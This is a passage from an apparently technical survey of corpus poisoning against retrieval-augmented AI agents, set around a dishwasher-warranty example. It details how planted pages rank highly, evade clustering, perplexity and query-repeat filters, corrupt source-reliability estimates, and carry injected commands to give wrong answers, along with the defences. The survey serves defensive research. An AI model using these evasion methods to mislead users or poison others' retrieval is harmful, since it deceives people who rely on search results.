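In this example, NQC falls only when planted pages make up all the results it is computed from. If it were computed from the usual 100 scores, five planted pages would raise it. A fall also wouldn't be a reliable warning, because many good pages can cause one too.

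Other predictors can be manipulated in the same way. A-pairRatio is higher when the top results resemble one another, as pages written to make the same claim usually do. If the planted pages have an average similarity of 0.95 and the bottom of the list stays the same, the ratio rises from 2.4 to about 6.2. The volume method would also give a more favorable estimate, since pages close to the query and to one another fit into a smaller box. Average IDF would hardly change because it doesn't use the results, which makes it hard to manipulate but also means it can't help detect planted pages.

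Using a language model to judge each passage separately, as in the QPP-GenRE method from Meng and colleagues, doesn't solve the problem, because a false page can still be relevant. *Illusions of Relevance* found that attackers can also get perfect relevance scores for arbitrary content by adding the query's words to an unrelated passage or inserting their own sentences into a relevant one. Search engines, rerankers and language models used as judges were all highly vulnerable.

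The closest experimental evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who also attacked CRAG, a RAG system in which a small model assesses the retrieved documents before the main model uses them. The attack succeeded on 74% to 78% of questions across three question sets, compared with 91% to 99% for plain RAG. Zou and colleagues attribute the high success rates to the planted texts' relevance to the questions, which is the quality CRAG assesses.

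*Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)* (2026) tests whether predictors can identify searches that rank harmful documents highly. Ordinary query performance prediction (QPP) methods captured only limited signals of harm. Methods based on language models did better, especially on high-risk queries. The experiments used existing test collections, so they don't show how well either kind of method would work against someone trying to defeat it.

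### How much the results get worse

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how far planted documents reduce the true quality of the results. They used 623 queries from two test collections, SciFact (scientific) and NFCorpus (medical). For each query, they added five documents that contained the query and some text from a set of prompt injection attacks. The table gives nDCG over the top ten results before and after. LSA is an older form of embedding search, and the hybrid method combines it with BM25. BGE-small is a modern embedding model.

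| Search method | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.662 → 0.255 | 0.308 → 0.181 |
| LSA | 0.295 → 0.119 | 0.221 → 0.131 |
| Hybrid | 0.465 → 0.183 | 0.267 → 0.160 |
| BGE-small | 0.713 → 0.271 | 0.345 → 0.205 |

For the three classical methods, nDCG fell by 40.2% to 61.5%. The injected instructions didn't cause most of the damage. When the planted documents contained only the query, at least one reached BGE-small's top ten for every query in both collections, and BGE-small's nDCG on NFCorpus fell even further, to 0.137.

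Much of the fall happens because the planted documents push good ones down the list. If a query's only relevant document moves from first place to sixth, nDCG drops from 1 to 0.36. With BM25 on SciFact, the top ten still contained a relevant document for 74% of the attacked queries, down from 80%. An agent that reads ten documents would therefore often get good evidence along with the planted pages, but one that reads only the top three might get only planted ones.

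An attacker doesn't need to know the exact query and may succeed by guessing roughly how an agent will phrase a search. Sung and colleagues tested this on 162 longer SciFact queries with the hybrid method. Documents with two randomly chosen words from the query, about a fifth of its useful words, reached the top ten for 39.5% of these queries. Documents with four words did so for 89.5%.

This was a severe test because each collection contained only a few thousand documents, whereas planted pages on the web would compete with many more genuine pages on the same subject. Sung and colleagues examined only the search results and didn't generate answers from them.

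Some attacks also transfer poorly between search engines. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) found that texts optimised to deceive one embedding model were largely ineffective when added to collections that other models searched. But the cruder technique of repeating the question in the planted text worked on all three embedding models that Zou and colleagues tested, probably because any search engine has to reward similarity to the query.

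### Looking for signs of planting

Planted pages of this kind have unusual regularities that a developer could look for. In the warranty example, NQC over the top ten rises to more than five times its normal value. An agent could be suspicious of such an extreme estimate.

*MEMSAD* (2026) applies a similar idea to the stored memory of an agent. Before adding an entry, the software finds its highest similarity to any recent query and flags the entry if

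highest similarity > average for harmless entries + κ × their standard deviation

The developer sets κ, the number of standard deviations above the harmless average at which the rule flags an entry. If harmless entries average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and κ is 3, the threshold is 0.70, so the rule would flag an entry that scores 0.89. It could also flag a harmless FAQ page that contained the customer's question word for word.

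Sung and colleagues measured how much a related filter harms retrieval. The filter rejects a document if it contains too many of the query's words, with rarer words counting for more. At a threshold of 95%, it removed every document that repeated the full query. It did little harm to clean results on SciFact, where nDCG fell from 0.465 to 0.440, but on NFCorpus nDCG fell by about half, from 0.267 to 0.134.

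Query length probably explains this difference. NFCorpus queries average only about two and a half useful words, and a good document will often contain all of them. In the warranty search, the filter could reject the manufacturer's page for containing "dishwasher", "warranty" and "period". A stricter threshold of 40% also stopped most documents that contained only four of the query's words, but it reduced nDCG on clean results to 0.082 and 0.065.

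A narrower filter can cause much less damage. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) removed only documents that contained a close match to the whole question, with its words in their original order. This cut the success rates of three older attacks to under 12% and had limited effect on accuracy when there was no attack. Honest pages seldom repeat a full question, though they often contain all the words of a short query.

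Perplexity has been less useful. It can expose garbled text, but a planted page needn't be garbled. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most planted texts also caught a large share of clean ones. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also found considerable overlap between the two groups. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) calculates perplexity for separate parts of each text, which may reveal a garbled passage in an otherwise fluent page but wouldn't help with a page that reads well throughout.

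Unusual vocabulary is another possible sign, but what counts as unusual depends on the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) gives the examples of "bypass" and "exfiltration", which are rare in general collections but common in computer security collections.

### Clustering

TrustRAG, a system by Zhou and colleagues, looks for planted documents that resemble one another. It sorts the embeddings of the retrieved documents into two groups and removes a group if its members are suspiciously similar. It also compares the documents' wording to avoid discarding clean documents that share a group with a single planted one. A language model later compares the remaining documents with information from its training.

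The table shows how often the attack succeeded on Natural Questions with a small Llama model, depending on how many of the five retrieved documents were planted.

| Defence | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Clustering only | 50% | 2% | 3% | 19% | 6% |
| Clustering and comparison with memory | 9% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Clustering works well against several similar planted documents but poorly against a single one, which has no others to resemble. The defense then depends mostly on the model's own knowledge, which also helps when every document is planted. In that case, the model still answered 67% of questions correctly with clustering alone, close to the 70% it achieved with no documents.

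Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't answer from memory. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. An agent needs search most when it doesn't know the answer, so this is a serious drawback.

Good results also resemble one another, which is part of the difficulty. Predictors such as A-pairRatio score a search higher when its top documents are similar, while TrustRAG and *SeCon-RAG* (2025), another clustering filter, treat that similarity as a possible sign of attack. Both interpretations can be right, since five retailers that copy the manufacturer's warranty terms would produce a tight cluster, and so would five planted pages with the same false claim. Honest results also become more alike when writers copy from highly ranked pages.

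### Camouflaged and varied pages

Attackers can also avoid the patterns that these filters detect. Jung and colleagues tested planted pages that mix false claims with ordinary content and don't repeat the question or form a tight cluster. With ten such pages for each HotpotQA question, the attack succeeded in an average of 61.8% of cases across seven defences with GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% with Claude Haiku 4.5. TrustRAG was the strongest of the defences, but its effect on NeoQA shows that this protection can have drawbacks.

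In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the style and reasoning of the planted pages while keeping the same false conclusion. One of these pages also cast doubt on the evidence for the correct answer. The attack matched or outperformed earlier ones in most set-ups they tested, and its advantage was largest against defences that look for clusters or contradictions. Varied pages may also persuade an agent more, since Chen, Ren and colleagues found that several seemingly independent sources misled agents more often than one did.

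When Jung and colleagues added the question to their camouflaged pages, the attack became more successful against several defences but much easier to catch with the filter that looks for the whole question. A filter for repeated questions is therefore still worth having, because attackers who want to evade it must give up an easy way of ranking highly.

However, camouflage may remove the only sign of planting that a predictor can detect. Suppose the five planted pages in the warranty search score 0.64, 0.63, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, and so mix with the best clean passages. The maximum score then rises only from 0.62 to 0.64, and NQC over the top ten falls from 0.072 to 0.062. Both values would look normal, although half of the top ten results are false.

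An attacker who can edit an existing page may not need to add new ones. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) combines several signals of poisoning, including odd wording, contradictions and unusual formatting, but acknowledges that they don't cover a changed value in an otherwise normal page. If someone changed "two years" to "five years" on the retailer's page B, its score and style would stay almost the same.

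Some planted texts are easier to find after they have caused a wrong answer. RAGOrigin, the tracing tool from Zhang and colleagues, starts from a user's report of an error. It scores each candidate text by how similar the text is to the question and how strongly the text leads the model to repeat the wrong answer, then separates the suspicious texts from the rest. RAGOrigin identified the responsible texts with high accuracy across 15 attacks, including three designed to evade it. It helps the operator clean up the collection, but only after a user has received and noticed a false answer.

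### Testing a predictor under attack

A developer can measure how planted pages affect a particular agent by adding false pages to a private copy of its search index. The test should include pages that closely repeat one another, pages that don't, and genuine pages with one fact changed. For each question, the developer records the estimate and the answer before and after planting the pages. The most important figure is the share of correct answers among the questions with the highest estimates, since these are the answers an agent would trust most.

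A small attack can reduce that share considerably. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, where the estimate had a correlation of 0.25 with the answers, the agent got 67% right in the fifth with the highest estimates. Suppose an attacker targets 20 of the 1,000 questions, and all 20 end up in that fifth with wrong answers. Overall accuracy falls only from 50% to about 49%, but accuracy in the highest fifth falls from 67% to about 60%. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the larger drop.

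## Estimating how reliable each source is

Retrieval scores don't reflect who published a page, so an agent needs a separate estimate of each source's reliability, the probability that its answer to a checkable question is correct. Developers can rate types of source by hand, infer reliability from links and reputation, or learn it from how often sources agree.

### Ratings by type of source

The simplest method multiplies each document's similarity to the query by a fixed weight for its type of source:

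score = similarity × source weight

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) set the weight for each type of source by hand. They gave 0.95 to peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 to government pages, 0.75 to established news, 0.70 to reports by organisations, 0.50 to blogs, 0.40 to user-written posts, 0.35 to unknown sources and 0.30 to AI-generated text.

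They tested the weights with ten queries on 120 health documents, including ten they had planted that made false medical claims. For each query, the software took the 15 most similar documents and reordered them. Precision at five, the share of the top five documents that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But across the ten queries, the planted documents still took 14 of the 50 places in the top five, down from 16. Their number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two.

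The gain in precision is hard to interpret. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon defined relevance by topic, regardless of source type, so it is not obvious why weights that ignore the topic would improve precision. The well-rated documents in this small collection may have been on topic more often.

The planted documents in the main test also had accurate labels, such as "AI-generated", which an attacker would avoid. Suppose the manufacturer's page has a similarity of 0.62 and a planted page has 0.60. With a weight of 0.70, the manufacturer's page scores 0.43. The planted page scores 0.24 as a user-written post, but 0.54 if it passes for a government page. It then ranks first, although it would have ranked second without any weights. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon found forged labels harder to suppress in their own test. The software should therefore determine the type of source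 from something an attacker can't easily change, such as the site's domain, and ignore how the page describes itself.

### Links and reputation

Search engines have long rated pages by their links. PageRank, Google's original method, scores a page highly if many others link to it, and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. This mostly measures popularity. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) compared PageRank with estimated factual accuracy for 2,000 random websites and found almost no relationship. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for estimated accuracy.

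Link scores also miss good sources that few people know. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues manually checked 100 sites with high estimated accuracy and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hwang and colleagues similarly object that ratings based on reputation are no use for obscure sources and may not match actual reliability.

### Truth discovery

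The third approach, known as truth discovery, needs neither labels nor links. In *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*, Yin, Han and Yu (2007) assumed that a website is trustworthy if it provides many true facts, and that a fact is probably true if many trustworthy websites provide it. This reasoning is circular, but their algorithm, TruthFinder, can start with an initial estimate for every site and then update its estimates of sites and facts in turn until they settle.

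*Knowledge-Based Trust* applied the idea to 2.8 billion facts from the web, each with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". In the basic version, every source starts with an accuracy of 0.8. The algorithm calculates how probable each value is, given the accuracy of the sources that provide it, then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its values. It repeats both steps several times.

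A source can seem unreliable because the software misread it. In an example from Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, four of eight pages gave Obama's nationality as American, two gave it as Kenyan and two didn't give it. Five extraction programs read these pages and, between them, returned "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. The full method therefore also estimates how reliable the extraction programs are. In RAG, the language model does the extraction, and it can likewise misreport a page by answering from memory.

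### How RA-RAG estimates reliability

Hwang and colleagues adapted truth discovery to retrieval in a system called Reliability-Aware RAG (RA-RAG). It estimates the sources' reliability before the system goes into use:

1. Write a set of test questions that the sources' documents address. Nobody needs to know the right answers.
2. Search each source separately, and have a language model answer each question from that source's top three documents alone.
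3. Use a second model to check whether the documents support each answer. If they don't, replace the answer with "I don't know".
4. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "November 2018" and "11/2018".
5. Hold a vote on each question. In the first round, every source has a weight of 1.
6. Re-estimate each source's accuracy as the share of its answers that matched the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know". A source that answered 120 questions and matched the winner on 90 has an accuracy of 0.75.
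7. Give each source a new weight, N × accuracy − 1, where N is the number of sources. Repeat steps 5 to 7 until the weights settle.

When a user asks a question, RA-RAG consults the sources in order of reliability, stops once four have answered, and takes a weighted vote among those four. In a test with 1,000 sources, this cut calls to the language model from 1,000 per question to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

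The check in step 3 keeps an unhelpful source from getting credit for what the model already knew. When the retrieved documents were irrelevant, a small Llama model still answered 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly from memory and made up an answer to another 23%. The check reduced both figures to under 5%.

The main experiments used artificial sources built from real and false documents. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with nine sources, each covering 60% of the questions. The reliable sources were right 90% of the time and the unreliable ones 10%.

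| Method | One unreliable source | Four | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 61.2% | 45.8% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Simple majority | 74.0% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
| Weighted vote with the true accuracies | 74.5% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did almost as well as a vote that used the true accuracies, even when seven of the nine sources were unreliable. This is possible because the unreliable sources each picked one of nine wrong answers at random, so they rarely agreed. With seven of them, a typical question had about 3.9 false answers and 1.5 true ones, but the false answers were split among the alternatives, so the true answer often had the most votes.

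Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on two politicians and a news account on X, cross-checking their claims against Google News. It estimated their reliabilities at 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checks. The method ranked the three sources correctly but rated two of them somewhat low. Many outlets had covered these public claims, and Hwang and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to specialised topics.

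### Weighing the votes in the warranty search

Suppose RA-RAG has estimated the accuracy of the sources behind pages A to D. With four sources, each weight is 4 × accuracy − 1. The last two columns show another kind of weight, explained below.

| Source | Accuracy | Answer | RA-RAG weight | Log-odds weight, 3 wrong answers | Log-odds weight, 20 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, manufacturer | 0.9 | Two years | 2.6 | 3.30 | 5.19 |
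| B, retailer | 0.8 | Two years | 2.2 | 2.48 | 4.38 |
| C, forum | 0.5 | Five years | 1.0 | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| D, copy of the forum post | 0.4 | Five years | 0.6 | 0.69 | 2.59 |

If all four sources answer, a simple vote is tied, while the weighted vote favours two years by 4.8 to 1.6. If B is silent, a simple majority gives five years, but the weighted vote still gives two, by 2.6 to 1.6. A source with an accuracy of 0.25 would have a weight of zero, since it would do no better than choosing at random among four answers.

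RA-RAG's formula is a convenient approximation. The model in *Knowledge-Based Trust* assumes that a source is right with probability A and otherwise picks one of n wrong answers at random, so it gives any particular wrong answer with probability (1 − A)/n. Its vote therefore multiplies the odds of its answer, against any one rival, by nA/(1 − A). If the sources are independent, these factors multiply and their logarithms add up, which gives the log-odds weight:

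weight = ln(n × A / (1 − A))

With three possible wrong answers and no vote from B, "two years" wins by 3.30 to 1.79. If all four answers were equally likely at the start, these weights give it a 27/(27 + 6 + 1 + 1), or 77%, chance of being right. B's vote raises that to 98%.

Log-odds weights are the better choice if the accuracies are known exactly and the sources are independent, but they are riskier when the accuracies are estimated from only a few questions. A source that got all ten of its test questions right would have an estimated accuracy of 1 and so an infinite log-odds weight, whereas its RA-RAG weight couldn't exceed N − 1.

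With 20 possible wrong answers and B silent, the log-odds vote changes to five years, by 5.59 to 5.19. Two independent sources would rarely pick the same wrong answer out of 20, so the formula treats the agreement between C and D as strong evidence. But D is a copy of C. Once the developer knows this and drops D's vote, two years wins by 5.19 to 3.00. RA-RAG's weights favor two years with or without D's vote, by 2.6 to 1.6 with it and 2.6 to 1.0 without it. A simple majority goes from five years to a tie when D's vote is dropped.

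### Copying and coordination

Copying is common on the web. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs, a false story that spread across many sources. Copying is hard for an algorithm to detect because honest sources that report the same truth also agree.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, look for shared mistakes to detect copying between sources. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third, with a few changes, and a majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. Ignoring the two copiers corrects two of these errors, and giving more weight to the most accurate source corrects the third.

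Under their formula, a shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer. Suppose sources make errors 20% of the time, every question has ten possible wrong answers, and copiers take 80% of their data from someone else. One shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, while one shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 40. A disagreement divides them by five. If the initial probability of copying is 10%, three shared correct answers raise it to 16%, but a single shared error raises it to 82%.

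A source that copies may still find some facts independently, so the method reduces the weight of its vote instead of removing it. With the 80% figure, D's vote would keep a fifth of its weight. The algorithm can't detect shared errors without an estimate of which answers are wrong, so it alternates between estimating which sources copy and which answers are true.

Copy detection works best for sources that overlap on many questions. If the sites behind C and D share nothing but the warranty claim, the identical wording is almost the only evidence of copying. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues left copy detection out of their web-scale system because nobody had made it work for billions of sources.

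Coordinated sources can do more harm than copiers because they can corrupt the reliability estimates. Suppose three of five sources give the same false answer to every test question. They win every vote in the first round, so RA-RAG estimates their accuracy at 1 and the two honest sources' accuracy at 0. It then gives the false sources a weight of 4 and the honest ones a weight of −1, and every later round produces the same estimates. Hwang and colleagues didn't test this case, because they generated each source's errors independently.

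A developer can prevent this by including questions with known answers and setting the initial weights from them, so that the coordinated sources start with low weights. When *Knowledge-Based Trust* took its starting accuracies from Freebase, a database of facts, the squared error of its probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054. The evaluation also used Freebase, however, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

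A handful of known answers may not be enough to choose between truth discovery methods. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared 12 methods and found that having few known answers biases such comparisons. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues observe that no method suits every case. They built VERA, a tool that combines several.

Checking sources against known answers also doesn't stop an attacker who behaves well at first. A site could copy correct facts until its rating is high and then publish one false warranty period. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge the related risk that someone may hack a reliable account, and suggest updating the estimates continuously. This limits how long the damage lasts, but the system would still judge the first false claims by the old rating.

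### New sources, shared platforms and single subjects

A new source has no record, and a short record can mislead. One remedy is to start every source at a moderate accuracy and let the evidence move it gradually:

estimated accuracy = (right answers + 3) / (checked answers + 5)

Suppose sources' accuracies follow one of the distributions in Hwang and colleagues' experiments, which has an average of 0.6. A source with no record then gets an estimated accuracy of 0.60, one with three right answers out of three gets 0.75, and one with 95 out of 100 gets 0.93. The starting value matters for security. If new sites began at 0.8, an attacker with a bad rating could move to a new domain and immediately outrank an honest site rated 0.7. If new sites began near zero, the agent would ignore a new manufacturer's own website.

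Sparse records are normal on the web. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues could extract only one fact from each of more than a billion pages. Their system therefore combines small sources until each has at least five facts. It first groups pages on one site that give the same kind of fact and, if that is not enough, treats the whole site as a single source. When they lowered the minimum to two facts, the calibration error of the system's probabilities rose by 29%.

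Treating all of a platform's pages as one source can mislead when many people write them, and research agents retrieve many of their pages from such platforms. A forum with an accuracy of 0.5 might have some members who are right 90% of the time and others who are right 10% of the time, so the average describes neither group. Hwang and colleagues allow a source to be a single account, which would separate the two groups. But most accounts post too little to have a useful record, and an attacker can open new ones.

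A site can also be reliable in general but wrong on one subject. Suppose 95% of the 190 prices on a retailer's site are right, but only 40% of its ten warranty periods are. The site's overall accuracy is 92%, which greatly overstates how reliable it is for the customer's question about a warranty. A separate rating for warranties would fix this, but ten warranty periods are only enough for a rough estimate.

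Easy facts can inflate a rating in the same way. Among the 100 highly rated sites that Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues checked, 12 had mostly trivial facts. One was a site about Hindi films that listed every film's language as Hindi. The researchers suggest giving less weight to facts that hardly vary. The test questions used to rate sources for an agent should be as difficult and specific as those its users ask.

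### Passing the ratings to the model

RA-RAG keeps its source ratings outside the language model, and the model answers from one source at a time. Another design uses less computation by giving the model all the documents at once, each with a credibility label, and relying on the model to weigh them.

Models' answers depend to some extent on which sources are named. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about invented people, places and products. They measured how much naming a source for each table changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

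Repetition reversed this preference. When one social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 models favoured the social media user. Repeating the table changed the answer probabilities by an average of 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single table changed them by six points, so the models reacted much more to the repeated text than to the number of supporters. An instruction to ignore repetition helped but usually wasn't enough. Further training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect in one small model from 33 points to seven.

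These models had to pick an answer without writing out their reasoning, which may have increased the effect of repetition. In the earlier experiments on product recommendations, extra copies of one source made no difference to newer search agents.

Explicit credibility labels had mixed effects on older models. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao et al., 2024) labeled each document as high, medium or low in credibility. On news questions where three quarters of the documents were fake, the labels raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 23% to 41% but lowered LLaMA-2-70B's from 43% to 28%. Reordering the documents by relevance, without labels, raised ChatGPT's accuracy to 43%.

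Pan and colleagues then trained models to use the labels, a method they call credibility-aware generation. They had GPT-3.5 write explanations for about 15,000 questions with labelled documents, connecting the labels to the correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 20% without labels, 32% with labels and 61% after this training. The training labels reflected only relevance, so the model had learned to apply them to a kind of problem it hadn't seen in training.

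Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, avoid training by changing the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the words before it. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel. CrAM (Credibility-aware Attention Modification) first finds the heads that contribute most to wrong answers, using about 100 examples with a false document. In those heads, it multiplies the attention on each document by

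(document's credibility − lowest credibility) / (highest credibility − lowest credibility)

and then rescales the attention so that it adds up to 1. For the warranty pages, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the multipliers are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. If C and D together had 60% of a head's attention, A and B 15% each and the question 10%, the share of C and D would fall to 14%.

The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions answered correctly from four sound documents and one false one. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for perfect credibility scores and the second for scores from GPT-3.5.

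| Method | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credibility scores | 10.5 | 11.9 | 16.0 |
| Scores in the prompt | 12.2 / 12.5 | 12.5 / 11.2 | 29.9 / 24.2 |
| Low-scoring documents removed | – / 21.6 | – / 23.7 | – / 26.6 |
| CrAM | 29.1 / 23.1 | 33.6 / 25.1 | 36.9 / 30.7 |

Putting scores in the prompt had almost no effect on two of the three models, even when the scores were perfect. CrAM worked better, but with realistic scores it beat simply removing the low-scoring documents by only 1.4 to 4.1 points. Its results with perfect scores are also somewhat inflated. Some of the false documents mentioned the right answer while denying it, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the models got the answer from those documents.

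Another drawback of CrAM's formula is that the lowest-rated document always gets a multiplier of zero, however high its rating. If three documents have credibilities of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93, the affected heads give the third no weight. Like Internal Prober, CrAM needs access to the model's internals.

Removing documents rated below a fixed threshold works with any model, but it depends heavily on accurate ratings. Pan and colleagues found that their trained model, which kept low-rated documents, did better than other models that discarded them, because filtering by imperfect ratings sometimes removes the page with the answer. In the warranty search, a threshold of 0.6 would correctly remove C and D, but it would also remove a forum post from the one customer who had read the warranty card.

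## Choosing among documents that contradict one another

Many retrieved pages come from sources with no useful track record, so an agent also has to compare what the pages claim. If the model reads them all together, one bad page can influence how it interprets the others. To avoid this, the model can answer the question from each page separately, and software can combine the answers.

### Reading each page alone

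*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this strategy in a system called RobustRAG. On multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote. Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different votes, so RobustRAG has two other ways of combining them.

One method is to count keywords. The software extracts the keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and discards those below a threshold. The model then answers the question again using only the remaining keywords. A keyword counts once per answer, so one planted page can raise any count by at most one. For short answers, the threshold is 3 or a fifth of the number of answers other than "I don't know", whichever is smaller.

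In the warranty search, pages A and B give "two years", C and D give "five years", and E gives "I don't know". The threshold is a fifth of the four answers other than "I don't know", or 0.8 votes, so both warranty periods pass with two votes each. The model must then choose between them without seeing any of the pages.

The other way combines the answers as the model writes. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately from each page, and the software adds up the probabilities and picks the token with the highest total. One page can change a token's total by at most 1. For long texts, if the leading token is only slightly ahead, the software instead uses the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

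Because one page has so little influence, Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers will survive any attack of a given size. Suppose an attacker plants one of the ten pages retrieved for a multiple-choice question. If the right answer gets five votes from the nine genuine pages and the runner-up gets three, the planted page can only narrow the result to five votes to four. Certified accuracy is the share of questions whose right answer has this guarantee.

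On 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a set based on news quizzes, the keyword method had a certified accuracy of 38% with Mistral-7B. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. When Xiang and colleagues planted a page containing a command to give a wrong answer, the method got 72% right, while ordinary RAG got 5%.

The protection can reduce accuracy when there is no attack. Combining token probabilities lowered Mistral's score on RealtimeQA from 69% to 62%. On a biography-writing test, the keyword method scored 65 out of 100, compared with 78 for ordinary RAG, because a few keywords can't convey all the details of a life. Reading pages separately also makes it hard to combine facts. If one page gives the dishwasher's product line and another gives the warranty for that line, neither page alone answers the question.

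### The largest group without a contradiction

Three of RobustRAG's authors also worked on a later system that uses the separate answers only to select documents. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe these steps:

1. The model answers the question from each page alone. The software removes pages that yield "I don't know".
2. A small language model trained to detect contradictions compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more, the software marks the pair as contradictory.
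3. The software builds a graph with a point for each page and a line between every contradictory pair.
4. It finds the largest group of pages with no lines between them, known in mathematics as a maximum independent set. With 20 pages, there are about a million groups to check, which takes milliseconds.
5. If several groups tie for largest, it compares their highest-ranked pages and chooses the group whose page ranks higher. If the groups share that page, it compares the next one. A group with ranks 1, 2 and 3 therefore beats one with ranks 1, 2 and 5.
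6. The model answers the question from the full text of the chosen pages.

In the warranty search, the software drops E as uninformative. A and B agree with each other, as do C and D. Since the two groups are the same size, the software uses search rank to choose between them.

| Search order | Pages chosen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A and B | Two years (right) |
| C, D, A, B | C and D | Five years (wrong) |
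| C, A, B, D | C and D | Five years (wrong) |

In the third order, C and D win even though A and B rank second and third, because the tie-break depends only on the top page.

A page's rank matters only when the vote is tied. If an attacker adds a third page that gives five years, the false group wins by three to two, even if A and B rank first and second. If the software instead detects that D is a copy of C and removes it, A and B win however the pages are ranked.

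Shen and colleagues suggest a variant that gives each page a weight and chooses the group with the highest total. If the weights are the source accuracies from the earlier warranty example, A and B total 1.7 and C and D total 0.9, so the variant chooses A and B regardless of their rank. A third false page from a source rated 0.5 would raise the false group's total only to 1.4.

### What the theorem guarantees

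If the contradiction test is perfect, the method finds exactly the genuine pages whenever fewer than half are planted. The genuine pages all agree, so they form a group with no contradictions. Any other contradiction-free group that contains a planted page must exclude every genuine one, so it is smaller.

The main theorem holds for an imperfect test if an attacker has corrupted at most a fifth of the documents and the test's error rates stay within certain limits. The chance of a planted page entering the chosen group then shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. With 20 documents, four of them planted, the test can, for example, wrongly mark up to about 1.6% of genuine pairs as contradictory and miss up to about 25% of the contradictions between genuine and planted pages.

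The limit on false contradictions becomes stricter with more documents, falling to 0.3% for 100 documents with the same settings. Shen and colleagues' contradiction detector is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These figures also include other kinds of mistake, but they suggest that the theorem's limits are hard to meet. But in simulations with 5% false contradictions and 20% or 40% missed ones, planted pages still rarely entered the chosen group until they made up about a third of the documents.

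The proof also assumes that the test's errors are independent, but an attacker can make them correlated. A page that gives the warranty as "two or five years" contradicts neither answer, so the test might miss it in every comparison. Shen and colleagues tried this kind of attack on a version of their method for long lists. When the planted page was ranked first, it got through the filter for 72% of questions, up from 61%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final model usually chose the answer that the other pages supported.

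Both guarantees also depend on how many of the retrieved pages address the question. In Shen and colleagues' RealtimeQA data, only 26% of the documents contained the right answer, so a set of ten pages with two planted ones might include only two or three useful ones. In the warranty search, half of the pages that remain after E is removed are false, so neither guarantee applies.

Newer consensus-based methods have a similar limit. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, add each document to the question and measure how it changes the internal state of a separate language model. They remove the documents whose effects differ most from those of the majority. This avoids the contradiction test, but their proof also assumes that fewer than half of the documents are planted. *PRA-RAG* (2026) compares the embeddings of many combinations of retrieved texts, with fewer than half of the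 texts in each combination.

### Results with one planted page

The table shows accuracy on 100 RealtimeQA questions with ten retrieved documents. Each cell gives the result without an attack, then with a planted page in first place, and then in tenth. The planted page contained a command, repeated ten times, to give a particular wrong answer.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
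| Ordinary RAG | 64% / 49% / 12% | 64% / 48% / 13% | 77% / 49% / 64% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 56% / 53% / 55% | 65% / 61% / 60% | 71% / 68% / 70% |
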